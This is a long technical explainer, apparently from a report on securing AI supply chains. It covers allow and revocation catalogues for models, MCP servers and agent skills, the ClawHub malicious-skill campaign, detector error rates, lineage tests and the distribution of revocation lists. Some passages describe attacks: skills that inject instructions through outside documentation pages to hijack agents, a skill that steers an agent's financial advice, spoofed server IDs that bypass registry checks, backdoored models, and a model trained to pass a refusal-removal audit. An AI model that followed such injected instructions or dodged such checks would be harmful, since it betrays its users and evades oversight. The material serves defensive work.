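| Digest, or signer plus subject | The package's SHA-256 digest, or the supplier's key and the product name | Ties the approval to particular bytes, or to one product of one supplier |
| Version | 4.2 | Lets staff find the entry when a security notice names affected versions |
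| Permitted use | Reading referral letters; contacting one address | Stops an approval for one job from covering others |
| Evidence | Signature check, scan report, results on 200 test letters | Shows a later reviewer what the approver examined |
| Owner | The IT manager | Makes one person responsible for renewing or removing the entry |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 | Forces a new decision |

The subject matters most in a signer entry, because without it, approval of a supplier's document reader would also cover the supplier's remote-control software. The enforcement point also has to check the version field in a signer entry, whereas in a digest entry that field is mainly for people, since the digest already determines the version.

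The permitted-use field only works if some component enforces it. Li and colleagues found that enforcement varies for agent skills, which can declare the tools they are allowed to use. Anthropic's Claude Code applies that declaration when it authorises tool use, but the company's Agent SDK doesn't read it. A reviewer who tested a skill in Claude Code could therefore approve a restriction that has no effect in production under the SDK.

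An expired entry also stops a working system, so the owner needs a warning well in advance. It is safer if the clinic's entries don't all expire on the same day.

### GitHub's registry for MCP servers

GitHub lets companies set up a private registry of MCP servers for users of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Under the default policy, "Allow all", the registry only recommends servers. Under "Registry only", it is supposed to work as an allow catalogue.

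The link between a catalogue entry and its server is weak. *MCP private registry enforcement*, GitHub's current documentation, says that the check compares only a server's name or ID. A developer could presumably give an unlisted server the ID of a listed one. GitHub also says that users can bypass the check by editing configuration files, and that the feature can't yet strictly prevent the installation of unlisted servers.

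The check may once have been stricter for remote servers. In November 2025, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* described checking remote servers by name and web address, but local servers by name alone. It advised companies with strict security requirements to list only remote servers. The current documentation makes no such distinction, so administrators shouldn't rely on the address check. They also need to confirm that each program their developers use enforces the policy. At the time of the announcement, Visual Studio displayed the registry but let every server run, whatever the policy.

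GitHub still labels the feature a public preview and doesn't recommend it for restricting access. It instead recommends a centrally managed settings file with rules based on web addresses. Users can't override these rules on their own machines, which prevents the simple bypass. But an address only identifies where a server is, and the server's provider can still change the code that runs there.

### A marketplace where anyone could list

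ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In early 2026, publishing a skill there required little more than a `SKILL.md` file and a GitHub account at least a week old. According to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the security company Antiy, the campaign's first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers began a mass release of 386 more. By 5 February, Antiy had traced 1,184 malicious packages to twelve accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067 of them. Sixty packages were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

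A listing on ClawHub therefore meant only that somebody had uploaded a skill. Li and colleagues point out that without verified identities, users could judge quality only by popularity, and that the attackers inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings.

Reports of how much of the marketplace was malicious differ widely. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) give by far the lowest figure.

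| Count | Malicious skills | Skills in the marketplace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | 2% |
| Bitdefender, February | Almost 900 | About 5,000 | Nearly 20% |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 8% |

Koi's count more than doubled, but its share fell because ClawHub was growing even faster. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included only skills they had confirmed by hand, and didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills, which is much closer to the other estimates, though many of those skills may not have been malicious.

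Antiy's total is higher because it covers everything that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including packages already removed. Antiy also attributes 677 packages to the largest account, where Bitdefender counted 354, so its figure may include several versions of the same skill, or later uploads. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up would give a meaningless 34%, because most of the malicious packages had been removed by then.

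Probably between one in eight and one in five listed skills were malicious at the start of February. Most of the malicious skills were near-copies from a few accounts. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703 ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues had collected, which left 193. They could confirm only 148 of these as malicious.

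A wider survey, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer malicious skills. It covered 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two other sites, neither of which vetted its listings. The researchers searched the files for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 candidates in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected, and attributed more than half of those to a single attacker.

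That figure could be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 and found clear malicious intent in only 95. But Liu and colleagues ran only skills that matched a pattern, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds, so they would have missed malware that waits longer. These errors are far too small to explain the difference from ClawHub. A site with no vetting can have very few malicious skills until someone with an automated upload script targets it.

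### Screening before listing

After the campaign, ClawHub began hiding any skill that at least three users had reported. It also added screening by VirusTotal and its own scanner, and in June announced that NVIDIA would help. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The skill fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice without changing the skill.

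ClawHub wasn't unusual in this respect. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries, including some that advertised security checks.

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, including four that hubs use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Most of the detectors use a language model, and their results depend on which one. The table shows each detector with its best-performing model.

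| Detector | Used by hubs? | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Yes | 92.6% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Yes | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Yes | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Yes | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillscan-security | No | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | No | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Yang and colleagues counted only the verdict "malicious" as a block and ignored "suspicious", so their result understates how well ClawHub's rules work. ClawHub also runs SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard.

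Many false alarms came from ordinary behaviour. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending a password-like key back to the service that had issued it. When detectors missed an attack, they had often identified the harmful behaviour but rated it as minor or dismissed it.

How useful these error rates are depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose all 157 cases reported in the wider survey of 98,380 skills were malicious, and a hub ran skill-vetter, the best of the six detectors overall, on every skill in the survey. It would catch about 146 malicious skills and miss 11, but it would also flag about 6,200 harmless ones, or 42 for every malicious skill it caught. On ClawHub at the start of February, with 341 malicious skills among 2,857, the same detector would catch about 317 and flag about 158 harmless ones. The real numbers could differ, because Yang and colleagues tested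 many artificial attacks, and detectors tended to do worse on skills from real marketplaces.

Screening is therefore most efficient during a large attack. In quieter times, a hub that blocks every flagged skill will mostly block honest developers. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports from ClawHub and found that 45.8% of all skills carried a warning against installation. Users who see that warning so often will probably learn to ignore it.

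Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding back skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them, which would have meant 534 reviews in their sample. The scanning itself costs less than a dollar per skill, even with the most expensive model Yang and colleagues tried. An organisation can also scan skills without sending its files to anyone else. In *SkillLite*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) screened skills in about 19 to 29 seconds each with a small language model suitable for local use.

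Human review can also fail. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which security researchers submitted a skill to a community repository. The maintainers accepted it after review, and every scanner cleared it. The researchers then put harmful instructions on an outside web page that the skill used as documentation, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

An open marketplace with screening refuses only what is recognised as bad, so it lacks the main strength of an allow catalogue, even if it calls its listings "verified". The clinic can reasonably look for skills there, but it should still decide for itself whether to add each one to its own catalogue.

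### The costs of refusing by default

A machine that blocks every unlisted file also blocks security fixes until they are listed. If the vendor of the clinic's serving container repairs a serious flaw on Monday and the IT manager approves the new version on Friday, the clinic runs the flawed version for four more days. Faster approval for security fixes would shorten the delay, but an attacker who controls the vendor's release process could label a malicious version as a fix. A short automatic test before approval is a reasonable compromise.

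Fine-tuning increases the number of approvals needed, because each fine-tune, a copy of a model trained further for a particular task, has a new digest. A hospital group that retrains ten specialised models each month would need 120 approvals a year for these models alone. It could instead approve its own training pipeline as a signer and have the pipeline sign a model only after it passes fixed tests. The group would then need few new catalogue entries, but anyone who took over the pipeline could sign a bad model. The approval should therefore limit what the pipeline can sign, for example to fine-tunes of one named base model for one task.

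Delays create pressure for exceptions, especially when a senior doctor needs a tool today. An exception is safest when it has the same fields as any other entry and expires within days. If the IT manager switches off enforcement on one machine, unlisted artifacts can run there until someone remembers to switch it back on.

Staff may also bypass the catalogue. Bitdefender monitored business networks and found that employees had installed hundreds of OpenClaw agents on company computers, using a single command and often giving the agents broad access to files and the terminal. An allow catalogue in the company's model server can't stop this, because these installations never pass through it. Blocking them requires control over the employees' computers. Approving useful tools quickly would also give staff less reason to bypass the catalogue. Nobody seems to have measured how often slow approval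 of AI artifacts leads staff to use unlisted ones.

### Matching the controls to the authority

Treating every artifact equally strictly wastes reviewers' time on harmless ones. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, argues that the controls on an artifact should rise with its authority, meaning what it can do once it runs. The argument uses four scores from 0 to 3:

- Authority (A) runs from a document that never executes to software that can affect production systems, credentials or regulated work.
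- Identity (I) runs from a changeable link to a fixed version with a verified signature or similar evidence.
- Ingress (G), the route into the organisation, runs from a direct download to a controlled route with approval and logging.
- Revocation (R) runs from having no record of where the artifact is to being able to find and block every copy quickly.

Brandes considers direct admission defensible only when

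min(I, G, R) ≥ A.

The minimum matters because one control can't make up for the lack of another. A signature doesn't help the organisation find copies it needs to remove, and a fast removal process doesn't identify the file that arrived. When the rule fails, the organisation can strengthen the weakest control, reduce the artifact's authority, use a trusted intermediary or refuse the artifact.

In one of Brandes's examples, a production model that needs custom code scores 3 for authority and 1 for each control, so its controls fall two points short. He predicts that closely audited organisations will accept such a model only through a managed platform. A tool server that can change a company's code gets the same scores, while one that only reads local files might score 1 for authority and need little control.

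The clinic's model handles patient letters, so its authority score is 3. Its digest, signature and catalogue entry might give it an identity score of 3. If the clinic can block the model centrally but keeps no audit record, the revocation score is 2, and the model misses the rule's requirement by one point. The same model on a test computer with invented letters might have an authority score of 1 and pass easily.

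The rule works well against the ClawHub campaign. A skill with access to an employee's files and terminal scores at least 2 for authority, and a direct download from a public site scores 0 for ingress, so the organisation would refuse it. The organisation would also refuse every harmless skill that arrived the same way, as it would under any allow catalogue.

Brandes's scoring does badly on the salary-leaking tool that Aun and colleagues built. With a valid signature, a controlled route and quick revocation, that tool could score 3 on every control and still send out private data, because the scores mostly measure how well the organisation controls a file rather than what the file does. Brandes includes scanning and approval in the top ingress score, but disguised code can pass a scan, and he explicitly leaves a model's behaviour to separate checks.

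Brandes's prediction that organisations under heavy scrutiny will move towards the rule also remains untested. He assigned the example scores himself, but the study he proposes would use independent scorers. Vendors already sell catalogues and gateways for MCP servers, as the argument predicts, but he accepts that this doesn't show that customers have adopted them widely. Unapproved use also poses a problem for the prediction, because the employees who installed OpenClaw gave a poorly controlled program broad authority. Brandes could reply that their employers never approved the program.

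The rule is more convincing as a way to decide where to focus effort, although a 2 for identity is only roughly comparable to a 2 for revocation. It also points to the easy option of giving the artifact less authority. If the clinic's document reader can open only one folder and can't change patient records, a mistaken approval will do less damage.

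## Can a revocation catalogue identify every copy of a bad artifact?

A signature stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in the signed file or steals the signing key, because the file's bytes and the public key haven't changed. If the clinic's document reader turns out to leak letters, its signature will still verify and its digest will still be in the clinic's allow catalogue. The IT manager can delete that entry, but has to hear about the flaw first. A revocation catalogue provides this information in a form that the enforcement point can act on.

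Waiting for certificates to expire can't replace revocation. A Microsoft certificate for other companies' boot programs expired on 27 June 2026, but according to the security company ESET, PCs still accept programs signed with it because the check ignores the expiry date.

### What an entry can identify

| The entry identifies | Sound software it also blocks | Bad copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
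| One digest | None | Any copy with a single changed byte |
| A range of versions | Builds in the range that don't have the flaw | Copies with a false version number or none |
| A signing key | Every sound release signed with that key | Copies signed with another key |
| A publisher | All its other products | Copies that somebody else publishes |

Suppose version 4.2 of the document reader has a serious bug that was already in 4.1. A revocation entry for the digest of 4.2 would still let 4.1 run. An entry for every version up to 4.2 would block both and allow the repaired 4.3. Revoking the supplier's key would block 4.3 too, until the supplier signed it again with a new key. That is excessive for a bug, but reasonable if a thief has the key, because the clinic can't tell the thief's signatures from the supplier's.

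### BootHole and generation numbers

Secure Boot, a feature of PC firmware, checks the programs that run before the operating system. The firmware holds a list of trusted certificates and digests, and a second list, called dbx, of forbidden ones. Most Linux systems start with a small program called shim, which Microsoft signs. Shim checks the next program, usually a bootloader called GRUB, against a certificate from the maker of that Linux system.

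The BootHole flaw of 2020 was in GRUB, and many companies had signed their own builds of GRUB, sometimes in many versions. According to the shim project's *SBAT.md*, blocking these builds took 3 certificates and 150 digests, which used about 10 kB of the 32 kB that PCs usually set aside for the revocation list. Together with earlier entries, the list reached almost 15 kB, leaving room for only one more event of that size. Revoking Microsoft's own certificate would have taken far less space, but it would have disabled too many sound programs and hardware drivers. Even a subordinate certificate generally covers a year of signed programs.

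Microsoft and its partners responded with SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting). Each program contains the names of its components and a generation number for each, and the program's signature covers these labels. The number goes up when the makers fix a security flaw. The machine stores a minimum m(c) for each component c, and a program with generation g(c) may run only if

g(c) ≥ m(c) for every component c in its label that has a minimum.

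Raising one minimum from 3 to 4 therefore blocks every labelled build of generation 3 or below, whoever made it, and takes no extra space. A company that modifies GRUB can also have its own number, as the fictional "Vendor C" does in the shim project's example.

| Event | Label in Vendor C's new build | Machine's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flaw | GRUB 3, Vendor C 1 | GRUB 3 |
| A flaw in GRUB affects everyone | GRUB 4, Vendor C 1 | GRUB 4 |
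| Vendor C made a mistake when adding the fix | GRUB 4, Vendor C 2 | GRUB 4, Vendor C 2 |
| Another flaw in GRUB affects everyone | GRUB 5, Vendor C 2 | GRUB 5 |

In the third row, only Vendor C has to release a new build. In the last row, the machine can drop the entry for Vendor C because the new GRUB minimum already excludes that vendor's faulty build.

### Boot programs missing from the list

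Shim has enforced SBAT only since version 15.3. In February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims, all version 0.9 or below, that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. They came from Linux systems, PC diagnostic tools and software for Finland's school-leaving examinations. An attacker could copy one of them to a PC that had never used the original product and use it to start a flawed GRUB that a current shim would refuse. Some of the 11 trusted nearly 100 other programs.

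Microsoft revoked the 11 shims by digest on 9 June 2026. ESET notes that nobody can reliably say how many more exist, because the public record of shim approvals only began in 2017. A revocation catalogue thus depends on a full inventory of what its signers have approved, and that inventory is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct.

Other gaps came from clerical errors. Binarly's *From Trust to Trouble* (2025) compared Microsoft's revocation list with the one on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body for PC firmware. In January 2025, Microsoft's list had 643 entries and the Forum's had 596. The Forum had missed an update from July 2024, and at least one of the missing entries was for a signed program that could run untrusted code. In 2022, the Forum had also listed two flawed programs by the digest of the whole file instead of the Authenticode hash, which is the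 digest firmware computes. For more than a year, those entries matched nothing and both programs could still run.

### One flawed driver with 2,500 digests

Truesight is a Windows driver from a security product. Versions before 3.4.0 have a flaw that lets an attacker shut down any program, including antivirus software. Check Point Research's *Silent Killers* (2025) describes a campaign that used version 2.0.2 this way. The attackers began with the original file in June 2024 and switched to altered copies about a month later. Check Point found over 2,500 of these copies, each with a different file digest and a valid signature.

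Microsoft's driver blocklist already had a rule for Truesight versions up to 3.3.0, but the rule also required a match with one of several listed certificates. The flawed version 2.0.2 had a different certificate, which the blocklist included only in rules for other drivers, so the driver still loaded. After Check Point reported the problem, Microsoft updated the blocklist on 17 December 2024 to cover all the variants.

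Since every variant kept a valid signature, the signed digest must have been the same in all of them. In principle, a single entry for that digest would have matched every variant, while an ordinary file digest matched only one. The UEFI Forum confused these same two kinds of digest.

An OMS signature does not allow such variants, because any change to a listed file invalidates it. But whoever alters the copy can sign it as their own, and on a machine that accepts signatures from unknown signers, it can then be blocked only through the revocation catalogue.

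### How many digests can a bad model have?

Even without an attacker, people make many altered copies of models. Each fine-tune, quantized copy, format conversion or merge (which combines the weights of several models) has a new digest but may keep the original's faults.

Suppose a developer discovers a backdoor in a popular base model and withdraws it. Other people have made 40 fine-tunes and 10 merges from it, so there are 51 affected models. Three publishers convert each one, at eight levels of quantization:

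51 × 3 × 8 = 1,224 converted files.

With one original file for each model, the catalogue needs 1,275 digests. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 41 kB, which is too much for the Secure Boot list but trivial for a model server. Finding the files is harder, because some are on private disks and anyone with a copy of the base model can make another at any time.

*EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. It found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, and in 724 of them (98.1%) the publishers shared no identical file. The contents were often similar, however. Among 23 pairs of files whose publishers had used different calibration, a typical pair matched in 81% of the bytes that could be aligned. The two files in each pair still have unrelated digests, so a catalogue entry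 that lists one file's digest would not identify the other.

Copies also remain after the original is removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied models stripped of their trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. It found 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 per original. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, and deleting the producer's repository would not remove those copies.

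Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, so revoking a few publishers could block many copies at once, but it would also block their other models. Uncensored models made up 80% of the largest account's output, and an organisation that wanted to block such models might accept the loss of the rest. Another of the three had published 364 of the copies among more than 26,000 models, so blocking that account would mostly block unrelated models.

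Warnings about a model aren't always passed on to its users either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged. More than 5,000 code repositories still referred to at least one of them, and the flagged models had 419 declared fine-tunes. Only some of the 24 fine-tunes of one flagged text classifier had inherited its unsafe file format. Saving a model's weights as safetensors removes a malicious command in a pickle file, but a backdoor in the weights may survive. Revoking every descendant of a flawed model would therefore block some that don't have the flaw.

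### Generation numbers for other people's models

A model's manifest could include a label such as "base model B, generation 1". If B's developer found a backdoor, it would release a clean generation 2, and machines would raise the minimum generation they accept. This would block every derivative labelled generation 1, including those nobody had found yet.

SBAT works because the people who write the labels are accountable to someone. Microsoft signs a shim only after a review, and a company that signs a component with a new generation number must include the fixes for that generation. Nobody has that authority over the people who fine-tune models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that naming a parent model on Hugging Face is optional and unverified, and that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. Someone who wanted to keep a revoked derivative in use could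 leave out the label or claim generation 2.

Fine-tuned models are also harder to repair than bootloaders. Vendor C can patch its version of GRUB, but a person who fine-tuned generation 1 generally has to repeat the work on generation 2. Many hobbyists won't bother, and their models will stay blocked.

Generation numbers could still work inside an organisation, or among publishers who sign their conversions and record the inputs. A hospital group's training pipeline could write the label automatically, and the group's servers could refuse any model without one. Someone else could check a converted file's label by repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did with GGUF files. But among models from strangers, the label would identify only derivatives whose makers had been honest about their origin.

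### Recognising a model by its contents

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derived model still resembles its parent. Several tests use this resemblance to find related models without relying on labels.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads small samples from fixed positions in a model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 known base models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes around two minutes. In one example, a quantized copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. On a small benchmark, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs.

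It misses some derived models that a revocation catalogue would need to identify. It found no match for a model whose makers had increased its depth from 32 to 48 layers by copying existing ones. It also can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers, because the two models share no weights.

Other tests compare what happens inside two models when they process the same text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tests on seven model families, using a similarity cut-off of 0.5 for every test.

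| Test | What it compares | Relatives found | Unrelated models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Internal activity | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF classed every unrelated pair as related, so a revocation catalogue that used it with the same cut-off would have blocked everything. A higher cut-off wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even after a correction to the similarity measure, one Qwen model scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against its own fine-tune (0.674). Models trained on similar data apparently develop similar internal activity.

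TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method, and its perfect score on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs is impressive. But it relies on attackers not knowing which texts it uses. If thousands of machines ran the test before loading a model, each would need those texts, and they wouldn't stay secret for long. A central service could keep the texts private, but organisations would then have to send it their models or trust somebody else's result.

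Some models are available only through an online service, so a tester can't see their weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send such a model random pieces of text and count how often it predicts the same next word or word fragment as the suspected parent. For T prompts, the similarity of models f and g is

μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T.

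The test compares μ with the agreement between g and each of a set of unrelated models, and reports a match only if μ is significantly higher than all of those values. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. It isn't designed to handle deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin.

### Finding the family but not the bad branch

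Testing lineage is right when the base model itself is bad, but often the problem is in one derivative, such as a fine-tune with an added backdoor. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that existing lineage tests gave scores close to 1.0 for all models with a shared base. A catalogue entry for the bad fine-tune, if matched using such a test, would also match its harmless siblings and the original base model, which the clinic may be using.

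Chen and colleagues propose a finer measure that compares the main directions in the models' weight matrices. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on 10% of a dataset, its similarity to the base was 0.976, and when they used the whole dataset, it was 0.889. The official instruction-following version scored 0.814. The measure can separate some variants that other tests treat as the same, but because it only measures how far a model has moved from its base, it can't show whether the model still has a particular backdoor.

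### What a false match does to a list that blocks

Two different files practically never share a digest, so adding entries to a list of digests doesn't make false matches more likely. With a similarity test, every new entry is another chance of blocking a sound model. If the test wrongly matches an unrelated model with probability f, and the catalogue has k entries, the chance of at least one false match is

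1 − (1 − f)ᵏ,

assuming the errors are independent. With f = 0.1% and 500 entries, this comes to 39%. In practice the errors would be partly shared, because many entries would be near-copies of one another, but the risk would still grow with the list.

With 500 entries, each comparison would need a false-match rate of about 0.002% to keep the total risk for one model below 1%. No published benchmark is large enough to show that. Even if every pair counts as independent evidence, zero errors on 672 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.45%, and zero errors on 107 pairs with a rate of up to about 2.8%. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a more direct way to control the rate, by calculating the exact probability that two independently trained models would resemble each other so strongly. Its method identified every related pair among 210 pairs. The calculation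 needs assumptions about how the models were built and trained, and the version that withstands deliberate disguise loses the exact guarantee.

A wrong match also has worse consequences when it blocks a model than when it only informs people. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a company might stop using a model, or retrain it from a clean parent, because of a wrong result. At the clinic, the server would refuse to start. A similarity of 0.93 is open to argument, unlike a digest match, which is easy to check by hand, so the IT manager would have no simple way to show that the match was wrong.

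### An audit for removed refusals

Instead of asking where a model came from, an audit can look for a harmful property directly. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tests whether somebody has removed a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. The audit compares the candidate with a trusted reference, normally the official model it came from, using two measurements:

- ρ is the difference between the candidate's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests, divided by the same difference in the reference. It is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as refusals disappear.
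- E₁ is the share of the change in the weights that lies along a single direction. Removing refusals often produces this kind of concentrated change.

The score is s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁), where z expresses each measurement as a number of standard deviations from the average. On 57 models with refusals removed and 37 harmless edits, the score reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen model with refusals removed scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless edit 95% of the time. With a threshold set on those same models, the audit missed 4 of the 57. When Hurtado set the threshold without one model family and tested it on that family, the audit caught 90% of the models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless edits.

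That error rate is too high for automatic blocking. Suppose a hub has 10,000 fine-tunes, of which 100 have had their refusals removed. The audit would catch about 90 of them but also flag about 1,089 harmless models, or 12 for each correct result. The true error rate could be higher, because the harmless models tested included none trained to refuse more often, and E₁ can't distinguish adding refusals from removing them.

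The audit also depends on an honest reference. If the uploader supplies a reference model that has already stopped refusing harmful requests, the candidate matches it and passes. Hurtado therefore wants the reference to come from the publisher's signed digest or hardware-backed evidence, so this kind of recognition still needs signatures. An owner can also train a model to pass the audit. One small Qwen model trained this way scored as harmless, although a separate safety classifier judged its answers to all 20 harmful test prompts unsafe.

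Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a review instead of a rejection, and the same rule would suit the lineage tests. A central team could run the tests across public models, have a person examine each match, and add the confirmed files to the revocation catalogue by digest. The machines enforcing the catalogue would then only need to compare digests, not assess how closely models resemble each other. The catalogue would still miss new and private copies.

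Those copies matter much less to an organisation that refuses unlisted files by default, because they can't run there. When a developer withdraws a base model, the clinic only has to find out whether its own approved model descends from it. It can ask the supplier and run a lineage test as a second opinion. It can accept a few false alarms because the IT manager reviews the result before stopping anything.

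## How does a revocation reach machines and running systems?

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's document reader learns that version 4.2 leaks letters and decides to revoke it. Somebody has to add an entry to the revocation catalogue, sign the new catalogue and publish it. The clinic's machine then has to fetch and verify the catalogue. After that, the enforcement point refuses to start version 4.2, but a copy that is already running continues until something stops it.

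### Exposure time

The exposure time E is the period from the decision until the revoked artifact can no longer act on the machine:

E = P + F + V + S.

P is the time to publish the entry, F is the wait until the machine fetches it, V is the time to verify the catalogue, and S is the time until the running copy stops. These times don't include the period before the decision to revoke, when nobody has noticed the fault, which may be much longer.

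The numbers below are invented for illustration. The connected clinic fetches the catalogue every six hours. The offline clinic receives it once a month on a USB drive. Each clinic restarts its server once a week.

| Longest delay | Connected, checks only at start | Connected, also checks running software | Offline, checks only at start | Offline, also checks running software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
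| Publish (P) | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Fetch (F) | 6 hours | 6 hours | 30 days | 30 days |
| Verify (V) | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Stop (S) | 7 days | 5 minutes | 7 days | 5 minutes |
| Total (E) | about 7 days | about 8 hours | about 37 days | about 30 days |

If the connected clinic checks only at start, fetching the catalogue every hour would cut the worst case from 176 hours to 171. Checking running software helps far more and takes little work, because the enforcement point can keep the digests of everything it has started and look them up in each new catalogue without reading the 14 GB model again.

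At the offline clinic, most of the delay is the wait for the USB drive. If the supplier knows who its customers are, it could shorten the delay by phoning the clinic. The IT manager could then stop the document reader the same day by deleting it from the allow catalogue by hand.

### Old lists that still verify

The Update Framework's *Security* describes two ways to attack a machine with old but validly signed files. In a rollback attack, the machine receives files older than those it has already received. In a freeze attack, it keeps receiving the files it already has, so it never detects that newer ones exist. In either attack, the files can be artifacts or catalogues.

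Version numbers stop rollback. If the clinic has catalogue 58, it refuses catalogue 57. They don't reveal a freeze, because the number never goes down, so each catalogue also needs an expiry date. A machine that is newly installed or restored from an old backup depends on the expiry date for both attacks, because it has no recent version number to compare. The expiry check needs a correct clock.

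The Update Framework (TUF) divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use. The targets role signs the digest and size of each available file, which here would include the revocation catalogue. The snapshot role signs the current version number of each targets file. The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement that identifies the latest snapshot.

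The specification of The Update Framework sets out the steps a machine takes when it looks for updates:

1. Fetch any newer root files, one version at a time. Accept each only if enough holders of both the old and the new root keys signed it, and check that the last one hasn't expired.
2. Fetch the timestamp file. Reject it if its version number is lower than the stored one or if it has expired.
3. Fetch the snapshot file that the timestamp identifies. Reject it if it has expired, if the version number of any targets file has gone down, or if a targets file has disappeared from the list.
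4. Fetch the targets file, and check its version and expiry in the same way.
5. Fetch the catalogue, and compare its digest and size with the targets file.

The machine also verifies the signatures at steps 2 to 4. If any check fails, it discards the new file and reports the problem. TUF lets the application decide what happens next, so a machine can detect a freeze and still run the revoked tool.

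### What a thief can do with each key

*PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), a draft design for PyPI, the public index of Python packages, analyses which attacks each stolen key would allow. A role can require signatures from several keys, so "stolen" means the thief has enough of them to sign for that role. The thief must also be able to answer the machine's requests. The results below apply this analysis to a revocation catalogue.

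| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new catalogues for a limited time |
| Snapshot | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Targets | Nothing without the timestamp and snapshot keys |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide new catalogues, or combine files that never belonged together |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Publish a catalogue that omits the entry or revokes sound software |
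| Root | All of these, by appointing new keys |

How long the thief can hide a catalogue depends on where the operator keeps the keys. Nesbitt writes that a freeze fails once the timestamp signatures expire, but a thief with the timestamp key can sign new ones, so the limit is the expiry of a file signed with a key the thief doesn't have. *PEP 458*, an earlier design for the same index, suggests that timestamp and snapshot files expire after one day, and root and targets files after one year. It also expects the operator to store the timestamp and snapshot keys together, since both must be online. A thief who breaks into that server could therefore hide a revocation for up to a year, while an attacker who controls only the network could do so for a day.

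Someone who steals the signing keys can also raise the version number so high that machines reject every genuine catalogue as a rollback. This is a fast-forward attack in TUF's terminology. To recover, the root role replaces the stolen keys, and each machine then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which clears the inflated version number.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the frequent re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader for revocation, since anyone who wants to keep using a revoked artifact has a reason to hide the new entry.

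### Web browsers and failed checks

Browsers have the longest public record of dealing with revocation. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuing authority can revoke, for instance after somebody steals the site's key. The oldest method is a signed list of revoked certificates. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) examined a list from Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority. It had 1,562 entries and was valid for nine days, so a browser that kept its copy until it expired could miss a new revocation for that long.

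Fetching a whole list to check one certificate is slow, so browsers began asking the authority about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). These answers could also be old, because industry rules let them stay valid for between 8 hours and 10 days, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021).

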